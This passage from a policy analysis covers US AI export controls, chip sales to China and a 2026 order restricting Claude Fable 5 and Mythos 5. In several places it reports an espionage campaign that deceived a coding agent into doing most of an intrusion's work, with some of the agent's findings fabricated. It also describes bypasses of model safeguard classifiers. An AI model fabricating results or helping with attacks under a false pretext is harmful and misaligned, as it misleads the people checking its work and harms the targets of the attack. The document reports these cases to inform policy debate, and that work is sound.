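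A fine would also come long after the harm. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can respond to a restriction on one model by saying it has switched to another. Pandit suggested that regulators could instead limit a model's access to the internet until its developer has fixed the safety problem. Unlike a compute threshold or a reporting deadline, that would address the route by which these agents did harm.

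### Thresholds based on expected harm

The incidents also raise the question of what a threshold should measure. Anterola and colleagues propose basing thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons on how much harm a model would be expected to add. Their proposal is aimed first at companies' own safety frameworks, whose thresholds are hard to compare. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to additional expected harm, while OpenAI's refers to what the model can do. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026. The same model could therefore trigger stricter safeguards at one company but not at another. The EU and California now require such frameworks, so a common threshold could become part of the law.

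For each type of attack, the calculation multiplies three numbers:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The model's contribution is the expected harm with its help minus the expected harm without it. Suppose criminals attack hospitals in a certain way 1,000 times a year, succeed 2 percent of the time and cause $5 million of damage with each success. The expected harm is

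1,000 × 0.02 × $5 million = $100 million.

If a new model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 percent, the total becomes $225 million, so the model adds $125 million.

Anterola and colleagues then multiply by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for access through a public account and lower for access limited to trusted customers. It can be higher for published weights, because users can copy the model and remove its safeguards. With invented factors of 0.2 and 2, the model in the example would add $25 million a year if the developer restricted it to trusted customers and $250 million if it published the weights. A compute threshold treats both cases the same. The method would also count the million small frauds that SB 53 probably misses.

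The numbers are weak. Anterola and colleagues describe their values for cyberattacks as illustrative, and they find too little evidence to propose any for biological weapons. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. By comparison, victims reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024.

If lawmakers used the states' figure of one billion dollars as a limit on the harm a model may add in a year, the limit would be 0.2 percent of the central estimate. Nobody could detect such a small change when the estimate itself may be five times too high or half the true figure, so regulators could not check a developer's forecast against what happened afterwards. They would have to judge the forecast's assumptions, and a developer that wanted to release a model could choose optimistic ones.

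Anterola and colleagues recommend that an independent auditor use the same tests and assumptions for every company, which could limit that problem. Even then, nobody can estimate expected harm before the model exists, and capability tests have the same drawback. Expected harm fits better as a second step after a compute threshold, to decide how much protection a model needs before its developer tests it on a network or releases it.

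## 2025: rationing chips and model weights, then selling chips to China

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Trump took office, BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It rationed American AI chips to most of the world and, for the first time, required licences to export the weights of some models. The chip rule of October 2022 had mostly been about China's military, while President Biden's order of 2023 was about dangerous models that almost anyone might misuse. The AI Diffusion Rule addressed both threats. BIS cited an intelligence assessment that AI models could enable advanced military applications, help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance.

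A state that wants to train its own frontier models needs a very large number of chips, while a group that wants to misuse a finished model needs only a copy of the weights. Both risks apply to data centres outside the United States. A Chinese customer could have models trained at a large site in the Persian Gulf, and somebody might steal American weights stored there. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) makes the case for worrying about such sites: Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015, and a government could more easily steal from a data centre on its own soil, or simply seize it.

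### Three groups of countries

BIS sorted the world by how far it trusted each government and the companies based there.

| Group | Examples | Advanced chips | Closed weights above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies | Britain, Japan, Germany, Taiwan | No cap | No licence for companies based there |
| Most other countries | India, Poland, Israel, Saudi Arabia | Licence, usually granted up to a cap | Licence, usually refused to local companies |
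| Macau and countries under a US arms embargo | China, Russia, Iran | Licence, usually refused | Licence, usually refused |

The cap for a country in the middle group was 790 million TPP in total for 2025 to 2027. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the cap allowed

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 chips.

A government could double its country's cap by giving Washington certain assurances. Small orders did not count towards the cap. Under the rule, a buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence (BIS, 2025).

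Companies could also apply for approval to run large data centres. An approved company from the middle group could install the equivalent of 320,000 H100s in one country by 2027. American and allied cloud companies had to keep at least 75 percent of their advanced chips in the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7 percent in any other single country. A company with a million H100s could have placed 70,000 in India. BIS required approved companies to have guards, vetted staff and a supply chain free of advanced Chinese chips.

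The country cap was too high to stop a country from training a frontier model. If a country put its whole allocation in one data centre and the chips ran at 40 percent of peak speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 59 days. A run ten times as large would take more than a year and a half. The cap would therefore have kept most countries behind the leading developers as training runs grew, but it would not have set a fixed limit on how dangerous their models could become.

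### Why published weights were exempt

The control on weights used the threshold from Biden's order, 10^26 operations, and covered only closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. American and allied companies could still move weights to their own secure data centres in most countries. BIS also claimed authority over weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology. An Indian developer that had trained such a model on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to send it to a customer in Brazil.

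Published weights needed no licence, however capable the model. BIS's regulations already didn't cover published information, and the agency judged that the benefits of open models currently outweighed their risks. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), it also exempted closed models less powerful than the most powerful published model, even if training them had taken more than 10^26 operations. The threshold would therefore "float upwards", as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* puts it, whenever someone published a more powerful model.

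Suppose an American company has a closed model that can help a non-expert make a pathogen. The company needs a licence to send the model's weights to a company in India. If a Chinese developer then publishes a more powerful model, the American company no longer needs the licence, even though its own model is as dangerous as before.

BIS had a sensible reason for this, since restricting a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. But that does not explain why the rule let a developer publish a model more capable than any before it. The rule also did not restrict access through an account, so the non-expert in BIS's example could have used the closed model without receiving the weights. The control makes more sense if BIS mainly feared losing America's lead to a rival state. BIS may have had little choice about publication, given its existing rules and a likely free-speech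 challenge in court, but in that case the fear of dangerous models spreading had only a small effect on the control.

### The decision not to enforce the rule

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2025), BIS announced two days earlier that it would rescind the rule, and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the agency, told staff not to enforce it. The rule's text stayed in the regulations until November 2026.

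BIS said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with other countries, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The diplomatic complaint had some substance, since Poland, a NATO member, was in the same group as Saudi Arabia. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) had recommended treating Poland, India and Israel better while still sorting countries into groups.

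None of BIS's reasons concerned the likelihood of the harms it had listed in January. It still treated China as a threat. On the same day, it warned that existing end-use controls could apply to chips used for training AI models, and that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world might break American rules. The chip limits of October 2023 also remained in force.

### The H20 and the limits of TPP

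Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall just below those limits. It performs 74 trillion multiply-accumulate steps per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368,

slightly under the 2,400 at which a data-centre chip could need a notice to BIS. Its performance density, about 2.9, was also low enough to avoid one. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, on a data-centre company's blog, gives its speed as 989.5 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is

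989.5 × 16 = 15,832,

more than three times the main limit of 4,800.

| Chip | TPP | Share of the 2023 limit of 4,800 | Memory speed, GB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 49 percent | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 330 percent | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 330 percent | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 433 percent | 6,000 |

The H20 has a low TPP, but its memory is faster than the H100's. Memory speed matters when running a finished model, because the chip has to read the weights from memory for each new token. A model with 70 billion parameters stored in one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. If memory speed is the only constraint, an H20, which reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, can generate 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 tokens per second for one user, while an H100 can generate only 48. The H100 regains its advantage when it serves many users at once, since it can then do more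 arithmetic each time it reads the weights. BIS had chosen a measure that suited training, and by 2025 reasoning models had made running a model far more important.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 and other chips with similar memory or link speeds. The stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected the restriction to cost it $5.5 billion.

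The letter filled a gap in the TPP limits, but the policy behind it lasted only three months. In July Nvidia said the government had assured the company it would get licences. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the change to a trade deal in which China would supply rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from the Chinese sales. Lawyers questioned whether this was legal, since the Constitution bans taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law bans fees for licence applications. Nvidia sold few H20s afterwards, largely because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying them.

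### The H200 and the detour through the United States

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy the much faster H200, with 25 percent going to the US government. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Under the revised policy, BIS reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X, which BIS named as examples, both fall within these limits.

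An exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

- sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them
- shipments to China will be no more than half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers of the same product
- the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test samples of each shipment

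The last requirement means that chips made in Taiwan must travel to China through the United States, where customs officers can collect a 25 percent import tariff. This avoids the problem of taxing an export. BIS kept the presumption of denial for H200s that go straight from Taiwan to China and for those going to Chinese companies' data centres in other countries. A Chinese company might therefore get a licence for H200s in Shenzhen but would probably not get one for the same chips in Malaysia, where American officials would have a better chance of inspecting them.

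The volume limit was generous. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s in all, about 85 percent of them to American customers. Half of that is 850,000, so China could have bought

850,000 × 15,832 ≈ 13.5 billion TPP,

or 17 times the three-year cap that the Diffusion Rule had set for a country like India. It is also about ten times the capacity that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's data centre at Horinger.

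Few of these chips arrived at first. Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But in July 2026 he told Congress that exports had been minimal (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By then Beijing was the obstacle. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, and that most of the chips they were allowed to buy had to stay outside mainland China.

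Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them, and gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

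### Should rivals depend on American technology?

Supporters of the sales wanted to keep Chinese developers dependent on American products, an aim that earlier chip controls had not served. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

The argument builds on the worry that controls push Chinese developers to improve Huawei's software. Moving programs written for Nvidia's chips to another maker's takes months, so developers who can buy from Nvidia will mostly stay. Without their money and effort, Huawei will find it harder to build a product it can sell around the world. In April 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Huang had an obvious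 interest in the sales. *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026) also argues against tighter controls. Castro heads a think tank with corporate supporters.

History offers some support. Winter-Levy mentions American controls on commercial satellites, which may have helped foreign satellite makers grow, and British controls on textile machinery, which mainly lost British companies their export market.

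Opponents reply that China decided to replace American chips long before Washington restricted them. FDD (2025), a think tank that favours export controls, notes that Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency an industrial goal in 2015. On this view, China will use American chips while it needs them and support Huawei anyway. Relying on American chips also does not make users rely on American AI. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* notes that Alibaba's open Qwen models overtook Meta's Llama in popularity, and that many Western companies run Chinese models on American chips.

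The chips in Hong Kong are the best evidence so far, and they support the opponents' case. Selling chips can make China dependent only if China is willing to rely on them, and Beijing limited imports even though its companies were short of computing power. Supporters could answer that Beijing had learned from years of American restrictions not to rely on Nvidia. That is plausible, but it also means the strategy may have come too late. Chips also keep working for years after delivery without their maker's permission, so Washington would gain less leverage from selling them than from renting them out.

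### Control, diffusion and leverage

Winter-Levy interviewed dozens of officials, company staff and researchers in late 2024 and found three broad strategies for AI exports, each based on a different guess about the future.

A strategy of control keeps the best chips and models within a small circle of allies. It appeals to people who expect dramatic breakthroughs within a few years, because even a short lead could then be decisive. It also assumes that China cannot become an alternative supplier. A strategy of diffusion spreads American products as widely as possible. Its supporters tend to think that AI will change economies and armies over decades, as electricity did, so how widely a country uses the technology matters most. They also expect customers to stay with whichever supplier they choose first.

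Under a strategy of leverage, Washington trades access to its chips for concessions, such as better security at data centres or a break with Huawei. Officials must judge correctly how much others want the chips, or they will either give up a strategic asset for too little or drive customers to China by asking for too much.

Despite its name, the Diffusion Rule was mainly a strategy of control, though it also gave the United States some leverage over countries that wanted a higher cap. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls it the "fullest expression" of the idea that the United States should exploit its hold on chips. Withdrawing the rule was a move towards diffusion. The H20 and H200 sales are harder to classify. The magnets were a concession from China, but the 15 and 25 percent payments came from American chip companies and did not make the chips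 any safer in Chinese hands.

### Did the objective drift, or did a new government see less danger?

Gupta and Reddie see this sequence as "objective drift". Because officials never gave a testable definition of the weapons they feared, the limit on computing power gradually became the objective itself. Anyone who wanted to change the limit could then argue about sales, jobs and industrial leadership. Gupta and Reddie note that Commerce dropped the Diffusion Rule without discussing the misuse it was supposed to prevent, and that Trump had no standard of evidence to meet when he approved the H200.

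They propose to define weaponisation by intent and effect. The definition would cover using an AI system to cause physical, digital or psychological harm or to gain a decisive advantage in conflict, and any system immediately capable of either. Officials would test systems against regularly updated benchmarks and adjust export limits based on the results.

In October 2022 BIS named nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and several other dangers, but it never tied them to the 4,800 TPP threshold. It did not say what a Chinese weapons designer could do with a chip at 4,800 TPP but not with one at 4,700.

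A simpler explanation is that Trump won an election and his officials judged the threat differently. It fits the Diffusion Rule fairly well. Before the inauguration, Winter-Levy had found support for spreading American technology among Trump's allies, including the investor Marc Andreessen and the incoming vice-president, JD Vance. People who think that powerful AI will arrive gradually, and that China will supply any country America turns away, have good reason to oppose a cap on India's chips, even if their views never drifted.

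A change in the perceived threat explains the chip sales to China poorly. The same administration restricted the H20 in April 2025, promised licences for it in July, and in December approved the H200, which has almost seven times its TPP. BIS justified its January 2026 rule by writing about American supply, factory capacity and leadership in AI. It did not argue that Huawei's progress had made American chips easier to replace, so that withholding them achieved less. That argument would have reflected a change in the threat model, though Huawei was still making far fewer AI chips than Nvidia. Trump said the policy would "support American jobs" and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Sending the chips through American customs also looks more like part of a bargain over money than a response to a new estimate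 of military risk, though the laboratory tests give it some security purpose.

Bargaining explains the sales to China better than a new view of the danger does. A clear definition of harm might not have prevented the bargaining. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 was precise, with named companies and a 50 percent ownership test, and the administration still suspended it during trade talks with China. BIS issued the January rule without asking for public comment, as the 2018 law allows, and it could rewrite a definition of weaponisation just as quickly. Gupta and Reddie's benchmarks would make it more embarrassing to relax a control without evidence, but only Congress could make the evidence a legal requirement.

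## June 2026: an export order on models already in use

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed an export control on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two AI models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. It was the first such control the United States had enforced against a model. In 2025 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security had planned to require licenses for exporting closed model weights, but it never enforced the plan. The plan would still have let people use a model through an account, which the June order restricted.

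Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. Fable has much stronger safeguards and was open to the public.

### From the release of Fable to its return

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and others spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the release. A person close to the company, quoted in the Miami Herald, said the government had approved the release.

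The letter arrived at 5:21 on Friday afternoon. In it, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic that it needed a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026). A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident of the United States, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night and left its older models running.

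Anthropic said the letter did not explain the concern in any detail. The company later said officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's main investors and supplies much of its computing power.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. The letter lifted the licence requirement on Mythos for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable remained unavailable, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because officials knew exactly who would be using it.

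Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. In a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Fable returned the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for government tests.

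### A foreign intelligence service with an account

The legal grounds in the letter imply a fairly specific threat. A foreign military intelligence service would use an ordinary account, find some way past the safeguards, and have the model find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. It could do this without any chips or weights crossing a border.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers deceptively presented the work to Anthropic's coding agent as defensive testing, and the agent carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about 30 organisations. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Some of the agent's findings were fabricated, so people had to check its work.

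Newer models are much better at finding software flaws. Anthropic reported that a preview version of Mythos had independently found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. The company says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

Government testers published some comparable figures in July, though Woodward and Rogoyski do not say which closed models they tested. One test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. The most capable closed models used an average of 20 of these flaws to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome. Another test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the strongest finished in six or seven attempts out of ten.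 The testers had switched off the models' safeguards and the network was weakly defended, so the results show roughly what an attacker could do if those safeguards failed completely.

Amazon reported a partial failure of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic trains Fable to refuse dangerous requests and also runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block suspicious ones. As a safety margin, it sets them to block many harmless requests too. Anthropic distinguishes a minor bypass, which only gets into this margin, from a universal one, which opens up a whole class of harmful behaviour. It classes Amazon's finding as minor and says nobody had found a universal bypass of Fable.

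Anthropic also tested whether other models could do what Fable had done in the report. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Fable had also shown how to exploit a flaw in one case, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted Fable back. But if the results are right, the report gave no evidence that a user could reach the abilities that made Mythos special. Officials could still reasonably worry about the next bypass, since only safeguards separate Fable's users from those abilities. Anthropic itself thinks someone will probably find a universal bypass eventually.

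### Does using a model count as exporting it?

Lutnick's "is-informed" letter relied on two powers. Section 744.22(b) of the BIS rules lets the agency require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence users in China, Russia and a few other countries. Part of Section 1758 of the 2018 Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Commerce had never used that power against a commercially available AI model.

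Both powers apply to exports and transfers, and it was doubtful that customers' use of Anthropic's models counted as either. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that the law was built around one party handing an identifiable item to another, whereas anyone can use a hosted model at any time. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS itself had treated remote use of cloud software as not being an export as long as the user received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the BIS website when the letter went out. The House had also voted in January to give BIS power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the agency already had it.

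For foreigners inside the United States, the argument depends on the meaning of "release", the term used to define a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights or source code.

Commerce might reply that users can copy much of a model's ability by distillation, as Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing. The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can, with effort, work out source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rules exclude object code. The comparison is stronger for users in the United States than for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export.

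Anthropic had another possible defence, an exemption for software that a company has already distributed widely. Using it would have been awkward, because the company would have had to argue that giving the public access to Fable counted as distributing it but not as releasing it.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal theory plausible on its face and distinguishes three things Commerce might be controlling.

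| Controlled item | Who would need a licence to receive it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who work with the weights, and anyone abroad who gets a copy | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Certain dangerous answers | Foreign users who would receive those answers | Someone has to decide which answers are controlled |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS had not treated remote use as an export |

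The letter covered any use, which restricted the most people and had the least support in past practice. The military intelligence power applies to a short list of states, but Lutnick used it to require a licence for users in Canada and Britain as well. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which gave a court less reason to decide whether it had.

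### Answers as controlled technical data

A narrower theory would control some of what the model writes rather than the model itself. If a foreign user asks how to build a controlled machine and the model gives a necessary and unpublished detail, the answer could count as controlled technology. There would be no dispute about whether the user received it. Rozenshtein thinks the legal definition of technology arguably covers answers that help with cyberattacks.

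Lutnick's letter named the models instead of controlling particular answers, and Mayer Brown notes that it did not identify any controlled item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use. A control on answers would be hard to apply, because published information is exempt and a provider would have to judge in seconds whether an answer contained unpublished information necessary for a controlled item. But it would fit the safeguards that companies already have, since a classifier can block one answer and let the rest through. It would also spare the great majority of foreign users, who never ask for such information.

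### Why Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An online account typically comes with an email address, a payment card and a network address. These suggest where someone lives, but they don't distinguish a French student in Boston from an American classmate. The order also covered any destination worldwide, so if use counted as export, an American travelling in Portugal was a problem too. Many people reach a model through another company's product, so Anthropic may know the business customer but not the person typing.

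Even a good guess would have been risky. Anthropic says it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. Suppose that there were 200 million users and that the company could guess their status correctly 99 percent of the time. It would still get

200,000,000 × 0.01 = 2 million

people wrong, and the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil" penalties for failing to comply.

With more time, a company could ask users for identity documents, as banks do. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed such checks. Identity checks would have cost money and put off many users, but with them the order would have done roughly what its wording required. The order was written for foreigners but in effect applied to everyone, mostly because Commerce allowed so little time.

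Nationality is also a poor guide to danger. An American criminal could have exploited a bypass as easily as a foreign criminal, and a foreign intelligence service can get someone to open an account in the United States. Commerce probably chose nationality as the test because its powers cover exports. Fixing the safeguards, which is how the dispute ended, protects against attackers of any nationality.

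### What foreign defenders lost

People who protect computer networks look for the same flaws as attackers so they can repair them first. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost both models without warning or any contractual remedy. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the order.

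Foreign defenders also waited longest for access to Mythos. The exemption of 26 June restored it to a set of American organisations that run or protect critical infrastructure. Some foreign partners still lacked access after Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June. Anthropic said then that it was still working with the government to extend access to other partners at home and abroad.

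Eighteen days without Fable probably did limited damage. Defenders still had other models, and Woodward and Rogoyski say that most successful intrusions exploit basic failings, such as outdated software. Woodward and Rogoyski worry more about later years, when a hospital or power company may depend on a model that a foreign government can order switched off in an evening.

### The arguments over the order

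Rozenshtein summarises the fullest public defence of the order, which came from David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown a bypass serious enough to make Fable work as a cyber weapon. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused. Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow, and that withdrawing models over such findings would halt new releases by every leading developer if applied as a general rule.

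Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce. Anthropic says CAISI later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see what technical finding could have justified withdrawing the model within hours, and the government has not published one.

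Some of the disagreement is about what should trigger a control. Hoefer contrasts a test of added risk, based on what a model lets an adversary do that other tools do not, with a test of capability, based only on whether the model can do something dangerous. Anthropic's defence depends on the added-risk test, because under the capability test it does not matter that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. Hoefer takes the capability test seriously because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. That argument is much stronger for published weights than for a hosted model. Anthropic cut off Fable in an evening, although doing so could not undo any earlier attack or recover any answers already used for distillation.

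A test of added risk is also harder to apply, because officials have to know what every other model can do. Hoefer expects this difficulty to push agencies towards the capability test, which nearly any frontier model could fail.

Critics in Congress focused on the lack of published criteria. Four members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence he had of a military intelligence risk, whether other models had the same capability, what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, and whether Commerce had followed the public notice process in Section 1758. Kessler told the House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review, in which the State, Defense and Energy departments normally consider licence applications, and that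 no such review was required.

Anthropic has proposed its own criteria, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They would score a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. The Amazon finding would presumably score low on the first. A published scale would at least let officials and companies argue using the same criteria, though companies that write it have an interest in low scores.

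The lack of criteria made it easy to suspect other motives. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over a decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein also cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable skills. But Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners on 26 June at the government's request. Officials were evidently worried about more than one company's models, even if they treated Anthropic more harshly. Hoefer mentions another explanation, a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

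The order damaged trust abroad, but the damage is hard to measure. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the order showed foreign governments and companies that they could lose access to American AI overnight. They point to rivals that took advantage. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as free of borders, and a Japanese laboratory promised frontier capability without the risk of export controls. Z.ai must have been developing its model before the order, so the order can explain only the advertising. It is less clear whether customers left American providers and stayed away once Fable was back.

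Graylin and Rosenwasser overstate how many engineers the ban affected. They write that it locked most engineers at American laboratories out of their own models, since up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born. But many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover. The ban still shut out some of the people Anthropic might have needed to fix the problem.

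### The executive order on review before release

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had chosen a much gentler approach to the same threat. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, told agencies to design a voluntary scheme within 60 days. Under the scheme, a developer can ask whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The developer and officials then choose those partners together. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days for government access, according to Tom's Hardware. The order says nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing.

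The director of the National Security Agency decides which models Trump's order covers, using a classified test of their skill at cyberattacks. President Biden's 2023 order had made reporting compulsory and used a published threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute. The new test measures the feared capability itself, so in principle the order can cover a small model that is good at hacking and exclude a large one that is not. But developers cannot work out in advance whether their models will qualify, as they could under Biden's order.

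The White House finished the framework in time for the August deadline but decided not to publish it. An official told Axios that the framework being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). People briefed on the text said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either phrase (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). It leaves out open models, including Chinese ones, though Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering adding open models.

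Only a few companies were present when officials discussed the framework, according to an unnamed source in Fortune (2026). Smaller developers and those that publish their models worry that such schemes could entrench closed models that seem to have government approval.

It is also debatable how voluntary the scheme is. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". Kessler's testimony supports that view. S&P Global reports that, when asked about the next company that might not come forward, Kessler replied that developers had now seen that BIS could restrict a model's spread if its maker stayed outside the scheme. The June letter may therefore have done more to secure cooperation than the executive order. Yet cooperation had not protected Anthropic, which had let the government test Fable before the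 release.

Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still secret in mid-October, so outsiders had little way of knowing how many models the government had reviewed or whether a review had changed a release. Conner also asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute, which helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, would need such access to help test the next model's.

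## November 2026: counting the chips that Chinese firms rent

Until November 2026, American chip controls were mostly based on the assumption that a rival had to obtain the chips. But a Chinese company can do nearly everything it wants with chips it rents in a country where their owner may lawfully have them. Suppose a firm in Shenzhen rents 5,000 Nvidia H100s from a Malaysian data centre company. It uploads its data and programs, and some weeks later it downloads the trained model's weights. The chips never enter China, and the Malaysian company owns them throughout.

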